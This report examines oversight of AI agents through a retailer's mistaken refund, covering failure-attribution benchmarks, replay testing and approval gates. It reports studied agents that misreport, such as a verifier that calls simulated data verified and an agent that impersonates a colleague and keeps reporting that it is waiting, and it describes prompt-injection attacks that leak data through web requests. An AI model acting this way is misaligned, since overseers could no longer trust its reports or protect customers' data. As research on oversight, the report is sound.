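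Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, to see what outsiders can learn from them. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring or traces. Only six clearly explained where a review would take place before a consequential action, four described an independent check, and two described a way to repair an action's effects. One explained how a person could challenge a decision, but that document was about AI in general.

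The numbers cover only the controls that the documents disclose. A research paper has little reason to describe a complaints procedure, and a company may have one that it has not published, though customers cannot use a procedure they have no way of finding. Shi and DiFranzo also chose the documents for their technical detail, and only one person coded them.

Developers need logs to repair faults, even if nobody else reads them. But a team that built the agent, controls the log and investigates the complaints is judging its own work. The retailer could give its internal auditors direct access to the stored records, so that the auditors do not depend on extracts the developers choose.

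A developer needs the full trace, while an auditor needs the permissions, versions and approvals. Shi and DiFranzo recommend a separate view of the record for each role, with all views linked to the same action number so that the explanations stay consistent.

Suppose the retailer discovers the mistake in August and asks the customer to return €200. She remembers complaining about a kettle and receiving a message that her money was on its way. To check the request, she needs to know which order the retailer refunded, how much it should have paid and who can correct the error if she disagrees. She doesn't need the agent's instructions or the name of the employee who approved the payment. If the agent's reply had included a reference number for the refund, she could quote it, and whoever handled her complaint could find the right record.

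## Finding the step at which a run went wrong

Even with a complete record of a wrong refund, somebody has to go through the entries to work out where the run went wrong. Most research on failure attribution concerns systems in which several agents work together, so it involves identifying the responsible agent as well as the step. With a single agent, the equivalent task is to identify the responsible component: the model, the harness, a tool or the person at the approval gate.

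### Two definitions of the decisive step

The decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, is a counterfactual notion: it depends on what would have happened otherwise. To write it formally, let Y(i) be 1 if the run succeeds once somebody corrects step i and lets it continue, and 0 if it still fails. Then

i* = min { i : Y(i) = 1 }.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from Who&When, a May 2025 benchmark of failed runs that many later studies use.

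Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = min { t : every continuation of steps 1 to t fails }.

Under this definition, a mistake is not decisive if a later component is meant to catch it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it two steps later, the verifier's step is decisive.

Suppose the retailer's agent had taken ten steps to deal with the cracked kettle instead of four. The run succeeds if the retailer refunds €40 for the kettle and nothing else. For each step, the last column gives an invented probability that the run would still succeed if it continued from that point.

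| Step | What happens | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the email: the kettle from the customer's last order arrived cracked | 90% |
| 2 | It looks up her orders: a coffee machine (€240, 9 June) and a kettle (€40, 2 June) | 90% |
| 3 | It notes that her last order is the coffee machine and plans to refund that | 30% |
| 4 | It opens the order: coffee machine, delivered 11 June | 30% |
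| 5 | It finds a second email from her with a photo of a cracked kettle | 40% |
| 6 | It requests a refund of €240 for the coffee machine | 20% |
| 7 | An employee approves, which releases the payment | 0% |
| 8 | The payment system pays €240 | 0% |
| 9 | The agent looks up the order again, which now reads "refunded" | 0% |
| 10 | It writes to the customer that the money for her kettle is on its way | 0% |

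Under the counterfactual definition, the run went wrong at step 3, because the rest would probably have gone well if the agent had planned to refund the kettle. Under the inevitability definition, it went wrong at step 7, because the employee could have refused until then. Someone looking for the first visible damage would pick step 8.

The repair for step 3 would be an instruction to match the product as well as the date, and the repair for step 7 would be a better approval screen. The inevitability definition tends to place responsibility on whoever had the last chance to intervene, which at a company with approval gates will often be a person. Chen and colleagues apply it only to components that are explicitly responsible for checking. An employee whose screen showed "damaged item, €240" and no email was responsible for checking but lacked the means to do it, so the retailer should not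 use t* on its own to decide whom to blame.

### Reading the log

Who&When contains 184 failed attempts at research questions. In 126 of them, a program called CaptainAgent had assembled the team of agents, and the other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team. Experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each attempt over several rounds until they agreed.

The benchmark came with three procedures in which a language model reads the log. In the first, the model receives the whole log and names the agent and step at fault. In the second, it receives the log one step at a time and stops when it identifies the decisive error. On the ten-step trace it should stop at step 3, but it has to do so without seeing the later steps. In the third, the model repeatedly halves the log. It first picks steps 1 to 5 or 6 to 10 as the half containing the error, then divides that half.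 This takes about four calls for ten steps, but the model cannot go back if it picks the wrong half.

None of the three procedures worked well. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, the model was not given the correct answer to the original question. Reading everything at once was the best way to find the agent at fault, but across the whole benchmark no procedure found the faulty step more accurately than random guessing. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that the benchmark's own paper gave higher step accuracies, up to 25.5% on the automatic teams and 8.8% on the hand-designed one.

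Methods from 2026 do considerably better. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, then follows those links back from the wrong answer to where the error entered. It looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It then selects up to four candidates and has a model judge whether repairing each one would have made the run succeed. On the retailer's trace, EMFA could follow the reply at step 10 back to the refund request at step 6 and the plan at step 3. *DeFA* (2026) describes a similar method and gives an example in which one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, a second compares two rankings at step 16, and the final count appears at step 19. The method identifies step 16 as the source of the error, which matches the human label.

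In *ASCon* (August 2026), Jiang, Ran and colleagues instead trained a small model on 3,208 failed runs whose causes were already labelled. The table combines both studies' results over all 184 Who&When runs. The percentages for EMFA, the three procedures and random guessing are averages of Liao and colleagues' results, weighted by the number of runs in each part of Who&When.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
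|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Whole log at once | 56.0% | 12.5% |
| Step by step | 30.2% | 14.4% |
| Repeated halving | 32.0% | 13.5% |
| ASCon alone | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 58.7% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon's scores | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| EMFA | 69.0% | 44.6% |

The two groups used different language models, so the small gap between the last two rows means little. Comparing ASCon's results on different data is more useful. It found the right step 63.3% of the time on new runs from the collection it was trained on, but only 20.1% of the time on Who&When. A supplier's high accuracy on its own test data is therefore weak evidence of how accurate its tool would be on the retailer's refund runs.

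EMFA also did much worse on the hand-designed team, whose runs are longer. It found the right step in 32.8% of those runs, compared with 50% for the automatic teams. Its headline results use GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but the three newer models that Liao and colleagues tried in its place all found the right step less often.

### What the reader needs to see

Who&When's logs record each agent's output but not all of its input. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the runs, a developer could not reliably identify the cause of the failure from the log. In April 2026 they released TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures that includes the full instructions and inputs for every step. It covers Magentic-One, CaptainAgent and a single programming agent, SWE-Agent.

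The best method tested for reading stored traces found the right step in 30% of cases with the full trace and 17% with outputs alone. It found the responsible component in 66% and 54% of cases, respectively. Leaving out only the inputs cut step accuracy to 19%, so most of the full trace's benefit came from showing each component's inputs. When the method could also rerun parts of the failed task, step accuracy rose to 33%.

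These results assume that the reader knows the correct outcome. Without that knowledge, accuracy on stored traces fell from 30% to 26%. The retailer would usually learn the correct outcome only after a customer had complained and someone had checked her order.

A full transcript may not show faults in the software between the model and its tools, such as a filter that cuts an email short. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) compared ways of diagnosing 102 failures, at least 46 of which came from this software. A model that read the whole log at once attributed 97 of the 102 to the agent's language model. Investigators should therefore check the other components' logs before attributing a failure to the model.

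### Where faults enter

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs in November 2026, 88 of them from Who&When. For each run, they looked for the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure. In the Who&When runs, this fault typically appeared 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later.

In 37 of the 88 runs, the fault came before the step that human annotators labelled decisive, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained a wrong assumption that the labelled step acted on. The fault was at the labelled step in 40 runs and after it in 11. The two measures differ slightly, because the decisive step is the earliest fault whose correction would have saved the run, and correcting an earlier fault might not have done so. But an investigator who stops at the first obviously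 wrong action will often miss the assumption behind it.

Early faults are also hard for automatic readers to find. A wrong plan can look reasonable until something later contradicts it. In Chen and colleagues' Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of a run and 52% for errors in the last third.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. Often no agent mentioned the evidence, as with the photo of the kettle at step 5. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

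An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%), but no response fully removed the wrong belief or other faulty state. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop returned in another form. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to an earlier point would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again.

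The paper opens with a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Alex in the company chat, then sent the question to somebody else and waited. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting. A label such as "failed to complete the task" would be correct, but a developer could not tell from it what to repair.

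The study has important limits. One AI model, Claude, annotated every run, and the researchers have no measure of how closely people would agree with its annotations. They judged, without testing, whether a restore or other safeguard would have worked. All the runs took place in test environments, nearly all involved answering questions, and none in the sample changed an outside system, so the percentages may be quite different for an agent that pays refunds.

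In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, the model provider's content filter crashed the agent in charge. This finding comes from a text search of all 184 Who&When logs, so it does not depend on Claude's judgement. In 25 of the 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the benchmark labels a different agent as the one at fault, mostly the agent that browsed the web. Methods that score well on this part of Who&When may partly have learned to repeat these labelling errors.

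### Testing a diagnosis by running it again

Blaming a step for a failed run implies that the run would succeed if that step were changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a claim about why an agent failed needs to be tested by making the change and rerunning the agent, because someone reading a finished log cannot tell a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure.

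*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) turned the test into a benchmark, set in the simulated back office of an online retailer. Agents look up orders, issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails, in runs that average 66 steps. A second model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the shop to the moment before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times, and another five times with the original action as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

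When the researchers restarted runs at random steps without correcting anything, 27.7% of the attempts succeeded. Without this placebo, they would have credited a useless diagnosis with those successes.

On 62 failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). The differences between models were too uncertain to support a ranking, and there were five failures that no model repaired. So current models can find a useful correction fairly often, even in long runs. Most of the agents that failed were small models, and the researchers kept only failures that an agent repeated reliably, so one-off mistakes could be harder to diagnose.

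In one case about compensation for late deliveries, the agent's email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models proposed a new email at step 43, and their corrected runs succeeded four or five times out of five, compared with one in five for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead proposed changing a refund amount one step earlier, which made the results worse. None of its corrected runs succeeded, while the placebo succeeded three times.

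Replay can also measure how much each step contributed to a failure. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted programming agents from many points in their failed runs and recorded how often they went on to succeed. If V(t) is the chance of success after step t, the loss at that step is V(t − 1) − V(t). On the retailer's trace, the chance of success falls by 60 points at step 3, which is two thirds of the original 90. It rises by 10 at step 5, when the photo turns up, and falls by 20 at each of steps 6 and 7. The shares add up to 100%, so responsibility can be divided among several steps. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest loss, here step 3, decisive. Their "point of no return" is a practical version of inevitability, which requires the chance of success to stay below 15% from that point on, with a stated level of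 confidence.

Four AI judges each tried to find the decisive step in 47 failed runs, and their answers were compared with measured changes in the chance of success. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step, and at 66% of the steps the judges labelled, the chance of success did not fall. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported a mistake in 8 out of 10 runs that had succeeded.

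The result is only limited evidence against the judges, because V depends on the agent's habits. Suppose the retailer's agent always took "last order" to mean the most recent one. Its chance of success would then be low from the start and would barely fall at step 3, yet correcting step 3 would still save the run. A judge could therefore be right under the counterfactual definition and still score badly here. Some curves were also based on few data. The researchers confirmed the location of the largest drop with their full number of repetitions in only 13 of the 47 runs. But the labels did fail as a guide to when to abandon a run and start afresh. Doing so at the measured point raised expected success from 44% to 57%, while doing so at a judge's label lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

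The measurement requires an average of 331 continuations per run. It also requires an exact copy of the earlier situation, which can be hard to make. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved states in a test environment where tools failed at random. The restored copies matched one another in all 24 cases but differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not saved the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tools would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run.

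The retailer should replay a run unchanged before replaying it with a correction. If the unchanged replay doesn't behave like the original run, the retailer can't attribute a difference in the corrected replay to the correction. The test also needs copies of the order database and the payment system, so that no real money moves.

### How far to trust the labels

Most of these benchmarks measure accuracy as agreement with a human label, but people do not always agree on the label. Chen and colleagues' annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They settled uncertain cases through discussion. In Shen and colleagues' study, a human and an AI annotator gave exactly the same answer on 15 of 30 failed runs.

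*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the answers of several experts for each failure, because careful experts can reasonably disagree about how the task should have gone. One expert might blame step 2, where the refund agent moved on without asking the customer which order she meant. Another might think that the photo was enough, and blame step 6. An attribution system that picks either step has found something worth repairing.

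Some failures also have several sufficient causes. Suppose the agent had also refunded another customer by mistake in the same run. The run would still fail if only step 3 or only the other refund were corrected, so no step meets the counterfactual definition. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault in 34 of their 95 runs.

A run can also fail without a wrong step, because the agent stops too early. Naagarajan and Streif studied 596 failures in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, using replay to look for an action that had made success impossible. They found such an action in only 66 cases (11.1%), and in about 2% of the shop cases. In most of the others, the agent had given up or handed the customer to a human while it could still have completed the task. For such runs, the investigator should look for the required action that the agent didn't take.

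Benchmarks that require one step per failure need a convention for these cases, usually naming the point where the agent gives up. On the data sets that Naagarajan and Streif examined, a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time. On failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. Canale and Soulis similarly found that forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step cut its score by 17.1 points. Anyone offering the retailer an attribution tool should therefore report how much it improves on the last-step rule.

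Researchers can avoid disputed labels by causing the failure deliberately. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting a single error, so the cause is known. *VERSE* (2026) also inserted faults, and found that a model reading the log identified the kind of failure far more reliably than its location. But inserted errors may be easier to spot than an agent's own, and a run with exactly one fault is simpler than many real failed runs.

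The gap between benchmarks and production is larger still. Most of the benchmark runs involve research questions or programming, and nearly all are already known to have failed. A company also has failures that nobody notices, so nobody will apply an attribution method to them. But the retailer has some advantages over the researchers, because its runs are short, its tools are few, and after a complaint it knows what the correct refund would have been.

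### What a deployer can demand today

The retailer can demand to know exactly when an irreversible action became unavoidable. The harness and the payment system record the approval and the payment, so finding step 7 doesn't require AI.

The retailer can also demand to know which component was responsible in most cases, provided that every component logs what it received and sent. It should not leave this diagnosis to software alone, since even the better automatic methods are wrong about a third of the time. Jiang and colleagues cite estimates that a person needs from several minutes to tens of minutes to diagnose one run. If the agent got eight refunds a day wrong and each took 15 minutes to diagnose, that would be two hours' work a day. At that rate, the retailer could have a person read every known failure and use software to suggest where to look.

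A retailer can reasonably ask for a tested correction of the decisive error. Whoever makes the diagnosis, whether a supplier or the retailer's own developers, names a step and a replacement for it, then runs the case on copies of the retailer's systems, five times with the change and five times without it. Five repetitions can confirm only a large effect. Five successes with the change against one without it is unlikely to be luck, but four against one could be. More repetitions are worthwhile when the failure is expensive.

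Software could diagnose some failures without human review if its confidence scores proved reliable. In *VERSE*, diagnoses with confidence above 0.85 were 95% accurate and covered 45% of the cases. The faults in those cases had been inserted deliberately, so the retailer would first have to check the scores against failures its own staff had diagnosed.

The retailer should also accept "unresolved" as an answer, because a contract that required a single root cause for every failure would mainly encourage the supplier to invent one. Some failures have several causes, some have no wrong step, and five of Canale and Soulis's 62 cases could not be repaired by any of 13 current models.

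## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

In the ten-step version of the kettle refund, the employee's approval at step 7 was the last chance to keep €240 in the retailer's account. The harness required approval there because the refund was above €100. The retailer could have set a different limit, required approval for another kind of action, or required it earlier, and each choice would have changed which mistakes a person could catch.

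### Forbid, allow or ask

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a rule that sorts actions in three stages. The harness first blocks any action on a list of forbidden ones. It then allows any action on a list of permitted ones. Anything on neither list goes to a person. To write the lists, a team asks whether anyone could undo an action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong.

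The order of the stages matters. Suppose the retailer permits refunds up to €100 but forbids a second refund for the same item. A second €40 refund for the kettle matches both rules, so the ban has to come first. The last stage makes gaps in the lists less dangerous. If developers add a tool that issues vouchers and forget to classify it, every voucher will go to an employee for approval, which wastes time but prevents unreviewed payouts.

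Huang and Zhou offer this as design guidance and did not test it. *CATWAY* (2026), a paper on robots that take spoken or written instructions, derives a similar rule from expected losses. In its simplest case, the robot acts when the probability that an instruction is sound is above an upper threshold, refuses when it is below a lower one, and asks in between. The thresholds depend on how serious each kind of mistake is, so a more serious mistake widens the range in which the robot asks.

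"Reversible" needs a more exact meaning before a team can sort anything by it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes, each with a default policy:

- **No effect:** the agent acts freely.
- **Restorable:** the agent acts, then notifies someone.
- **Compensable:** a known further action makes up for the mistake at a limited cost. The agent asks, or stays within a budget approved in advance.
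- **Hard to recover:** recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. The agent asks every time.
- **Irreversible:** the agent never acts alone.

The rule also depends on severity. Like Tomašev and colleagues, Waghmare and Sufi count emails to customers as irreversible, so their default would require an employee to approve every one. But they say that their reversibility classes do not replace an assessment of severity. The retailer could combine reversibility and severity as follows.

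| Action | Reversibility | Damage if wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | No effect | None while the data stays inside | Allow |
| Add a note to a customer's file | Restorable | Slight | Allow |
| Cancel an order that nobody has packed | Compensable | Slight | Allow, and list it for staff |
| Refund up to €100 | Hard to recover | Small | Allow, up to a daily total |
| Refund above €100 | Hard to recover | Hundreds of euros | Ask |
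| Email confirming a refund | Irreversible | Small | Allow |
| Email about an injury from a faulty product | Irreversible | Possibly large | Ask |
| Delete customer records | Irreversible | Could close the business | Forbid |

The daily total is needed because individually harmless actions can add up. An agent could pay €240 as three refunds of €80, each below the limit. Several agents can create the same problem together, even if none of them repeats an action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft published through the industry group MLCommons, gives the example of one agent that retrieves data, another that builds a transaction from it and a third that submits it. No single agent has the power to do all three, so a rule written for each agent separately would miss the combined action.

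Hsu and colleagues also grade twelve classes of action for banks. Drafting for a person is fully reversible, writing to a customer is hard to reverse, and releasing a payment or filing a report with a regulator is irreversible. Changing permissions and creating more agents are at the far end of the scale because they expand what the system can do next.

### Why an undo command is not enough

Waghmare and Sufi count an action as restorable only if somebody has recorded the full earlier state, whoever is responsible can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log of old prices meets the first requirement, but the last is no longer met once a customer buys the coffee machine for €24.

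Restoring the earlier state can also destroy work done since. In one of their experiments, an agent edited a text file and a second writer then changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both changes in all four variants of the file. Merging the versions instead kept the later work, but when both edits touched the same line, the merge stopped and left the file for a person to resolve. If the retailer's agent had damaged the shared returns policy on Monday and staff had updated it on Tuesday, restoring the backup on Wednesday would erase the staff's update.

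An action's outcome sometimes depends on details that a rule is unlikely to cover. When the researchers closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft and then reopened it, Chromium and Firefox recovered plain text but Safari didn't, and none of the three recovered a draft in a rich-text editor.

The experiments were small, and the researchers chose cases likely to reveal problems, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often. People can also disagree about the classification. Sufi reviewed 148 ratings from the researchers' draft catalogue of tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and agreed with the draft on only 75. Where he disagreed, he usually chose a stricter class, partly because he made different assumptions about who might see a change or who could repair it. So a retailer should write down the reason for each rating, so that a colleague can challenge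 it.

The labels that come with tools are not enough to decide which actions need a person's approval. Many tools connect to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Suppliers can use it to mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but not to indicate that a mistake is compensable. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their five classes, 118 of 481 tools were put in a different class from the one in the draft catalogue. For 61 of those, the difference changed whether the agent would need approval.

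The same action can also become riskier during a run. Opening a web page looks like reading, but an agent that has just read customers' addresses could send them out in the page request. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to 2,158 recorded runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained planted attacks. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action.

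| Rule | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack actions held, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only for high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask for every action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 |
| Also ask before outside contact once the agent has read data | 1,904 | 29 |

Asking for approval only for severe actions led to 43% fewer requests than asking about every change, but it let 20 of the 29 attack actions through. The strictest rule added only nine requests, and its whole advantage came from treating web visits as possible leaks. These results come from replaying old recordings without human reviewers, so an action counted as "held" is one that a reviewer would have seen and might still have approved.

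### What the person approves

Once an action needs a person, the retailer has to decide what to put in front of that person. The design review by Wang and colleagues, which covers 59 papers and 26 security plug-ins as well as the 21 products mentioned earlier, shows how much this varies. The retailer's main options would be these:

| What the employee approves | Example at the retailer | Can catch | Can miss |
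|---|---|---|---|
| A plan | "Refund the coffee machine, then write to the customer" | A wrong intention, before any work | A departure from the plan |
| A single action | One refund of €240 | A wrong order or amount | A pattern across many refunds |
| A batch | All refunds since noon | Duplicates and unusual totals | One odd case in a long list |
| A wider permission | Refunds up to €300 during a product recall | A limit that is too generous | Every later mistake within the limit |
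| A finished result | The refund and reply, ready to send | A mismatch between the two | Anything that has already taken effect |

Most of the 15 products that request approval during a run do so for single commands or tool calls. Devin, a programming agent, requests approval of its plan and later of the finished code. Codex and Gemini CLI, two other programming agents, can ask the user for wider access. IsolateGPT, a research system, bundles related actions to reduce the number of approval requests.

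Approving a finished result gives the employee the most information, but it works only if the agent prepares drafts. This is easier in programming, because an agent can change a copy of the code and show exactly which lines differ from the original. The retailer could do something similar by having the agent prepare the refund and the reply together. An employee who saw "coffee machine, €240" next to a message about a kettle would have a fair chance of noticing the mismatch. If the employee approved the payment and the email separately, the mismatch would appear only after the money had been sent.

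Wang and colleagues found that the most informative displays, such as plans and line-by-line changes, accompany the rarer kinds of approval. Everyday requests often show only the raw command, and in some products they show little more than a question about whether to allow the action. Many products offer "always allow" beside "yes" and "no", which avoids the next interruption but also removes the next check. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the reviewer edit an action before approving it. The retailer's employee could then correct the order number and the amount instead of rejecting the refund and relying on the agent to work out why.

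Designers can reduce how often an agent asks for approval in several ways. According to the review, Anthropic reported 84% fewer requests in its programming agent Claude Code when the agent worked in a sandbox and asked only before acting outside it. A research system called RTBAS requests approval only for actions it estimates are risky. In tests, it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the amount of useful work completed by 2%, but no product in the review had adopted the method.

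Researchers have studied approval little compared with how much it is used. Only five of the 59 papers propose a mechanism for approval during a run. Another 13 cover labelling data as trustworthy or automatically checking whether an action fits the user's request, and none of the 21 products used either. These counts reflect what companies chose to build, which is too little to support Wang and colleagues' claim of large-scale validation of human involvement. Their review also describes approval in its present form as "broken" because people tire of it. It relies on public documents, so it could have missed safeguards that companies don't disclose.

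Practice has changed since the review's cut-off in April 2026, when it found no product that relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that, on several subscription plans, a classifier now checks each tool call instead of the user being asked for approval. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, the classifier blocks risky actions and the agent has to find another way, and the user is told only if the agent keeps being blocked. Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes* adds that a user's own list of forbidden actions applies in every mode. The three stages remain, but a classifier now handles most of the actions that used to need a person's approval.

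Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that in internal evaluations the classifier caught more dangerous actions than developers who clicked through the requests by hand. This is a company's account of its own product, and it concerns programming. A classifier trained to spot destructive commands may be unable to identify which appliance a customer meant by "my last order".

### Whether a gate is worth its cost

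Every gate costs staff time and occasionally stops something that was fine. To compare this with the benefit, let

- p be the chance that the action is wrong,
- L the loss that stopping a wrong action avoids,
- d the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops,
- c the cost of one review,
- f the share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks, and
- b the cost of one such block.

Without a gate, the expected loss per action is p·L. With one, the retailer pays for the review, still suffers the mistakes that the reviewer misses, and pays for wrongful blocks, which comes to c + p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·f·b. The gate pays when the second sum is smaller, which simplifies to

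p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·b.

In this invented example, 1% of refunds are wrong, and each wrong refund causes an avoidable loss of €400. A review costs €1.50, about three minutes of an employee's time at €30 an hour. The reviewer also wrongly blocks 2% of correct refunds, and each of these mistakes costs €5 in extra emails and customer annoyance. The right-hand side is then €1.50 + 0.99 × 0.02 × €5, or about €1.60 per refund.

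| Share of wrong refunds the reviewer stops | Benefit per refund | Cost per refund | Does the gate pay? | Error rate needed for it to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | €4.00 | €1.60 | Yes | 0.40% |
| 70% | €2.80 | €1.60 | Yes | 0.57% |
| 30% | €1.20 | €1.60 | No | 1.33% |

The gate breaks even when the reviewer stops 40% of the wrong refunds. The retailer needs to measure whether its reviewers do that well, because if it assumes that human review catches every wrong refund, it will build gates that lose money.

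Simpler versions of this test are well established. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the standard version, which recommends review when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss from the fault. This version assumes a perfect reviewer. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that remain after review. In this report's notation, its rule is p·d·L > c, which is the test above without the cost of wrongful blocks.

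The retailer can also use the test to set the limit above which refunds need approval. With a 1% error rate and a reviewer who stops 70% of mistakes, the avoidable loss has to reach about €228 before a gate saves more than it costs. On these figures, the retailer's €100 limit would be too low, and even the kettle mistake, which cost €200, would be below the threshold.

But the average error rate covers cases of very different difficulty. An email about "my last order" is easy to handle if the customer has only one order, but easy to get wrong if the customer has two recent ones. If the agent gets 5% of these harder cases wrong, a gate on a possible €200 loss prevents an average loss of €7.00 per refund, at the same cost of €1.60. The retailer might do better to require approval whenever a customer has several recent orders and the email does not name the product, whatever the amount. The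 database and a simple text search could trigger this gate without relying on the agent to detect its own uncertainty.

A cheap way to undo mistakes lowers L. If staff notice a share u of the mistakes in time and reverse each one for a cost k, the loss that a gate could avoid falls to

L′ = u·k + (1 − u)·L.

Suppose the retailer pays refunds as shop credit, which it can withdraw until the customer spends it. If staff find nine mistakes in ten and correct each for €5, L′ is €44.50. Even a perfect reviewer would then save only 45 cents per refund, so the gate should go. If they find only half, L′ is €202.50, and with a reviewer who stops 70% the gate falls just short of paying, at €1.42 against €1.60. Most of the gain comes from noticing mistakes, so money spent on sampling finished refunds may do more than a better undo button. (Customers who paid by card may of course be entitled to money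 and not credit.)

### Where the calculation breaks down

The retailer will rarely know p. If its agent handles 50 test refunds without a mistake, the true error rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes about 300 faultless refunds to rule out a rate above 1%. With the other figures unchanged, a gate's benefit would be €16.80 per refund at a 6% error rate but only €0.28 at 0.1%, so a small test can't settle whether the gate is worthwhile. It is sensible to start with the gate and collect the data while it is in place.

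Very rare and very large losses are even harder to assess, because no realistic amount of testing will show how often they occur. Suppose losing the customer records would cost €2 million. If the agent deletes them once in 100,000 runs, a gate that stops 70% of such mistakes is worth €14 per run. If it deletes them once in two million runs, the gate is worth 70 cents per run, too little to justify it. Nobody could tell these rates apart in advance. An average also treats a loss that closes the business as if the retailer could spread it over many good years. Deletion therefore belongs on the forbidden list, where no estimate of p is needed.

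Some actions need a person's approval even when the check costs more than the losses it prevents. The EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match, with no exception for cases where the second check isn't worth the money. A report to a regulator has legal effect as soon as a bank files it. Also, L as defined here counts only the retailer's losses. When the agent refuses a valid claim, the customer loses €240 and the retailer saves it, so a retailer that used only this test would never have a person check refusals.

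The test also treats each action separately, although later steps build on earlier ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm from an unreviewed action grow with the share a of actions that nobody reviews. The cost per action is

T(a) = c·(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + βa),

where c is again the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action and β measures how strongly errors spread. If errors do not spread, the best policy is to review everything when h exceeds c and nothing otherwise. If they do, partial review can be best. In the book's illustration, an agent whose expected harm is 80% of the review cost should still have almost all its actions reviewed, although the simple comparison would say none. The numbers are invented, but they give a reason to lean towards a gate when the two sides are close and the action feeds into others.

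*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* lists problems with human review: differences in reviewers' skill, correlated errors, queue delays and mistakes that the review itself introduces. At the retailer, correlated errors are the most likely of these if employees see only the agent's summary.

Finally, there may be too little time for a person to approve each action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and defend software, compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. When the available time is shorter, the organisation must either let the system act within limits or not automate the action. Banks already face this with card fraud, where software accepts or declines a payment within milliseconds.

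### When to interrupt a run

In a longer task, the retailer also has to decide how often to check the agent's work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat this as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise three commercial agents on tasks such as planning a trip or filling a shopping cart. Seven disliked being able to confirm only at the end. When something was wrong, the participants usually went back to the beginning, looked for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

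The model turns this habit into a calculation of time. Suppose a person has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task correctly is

T(i, j) = t + P·V(j) + Σ q(m)·[D(m) + k + R(m) + V(m − 1)].

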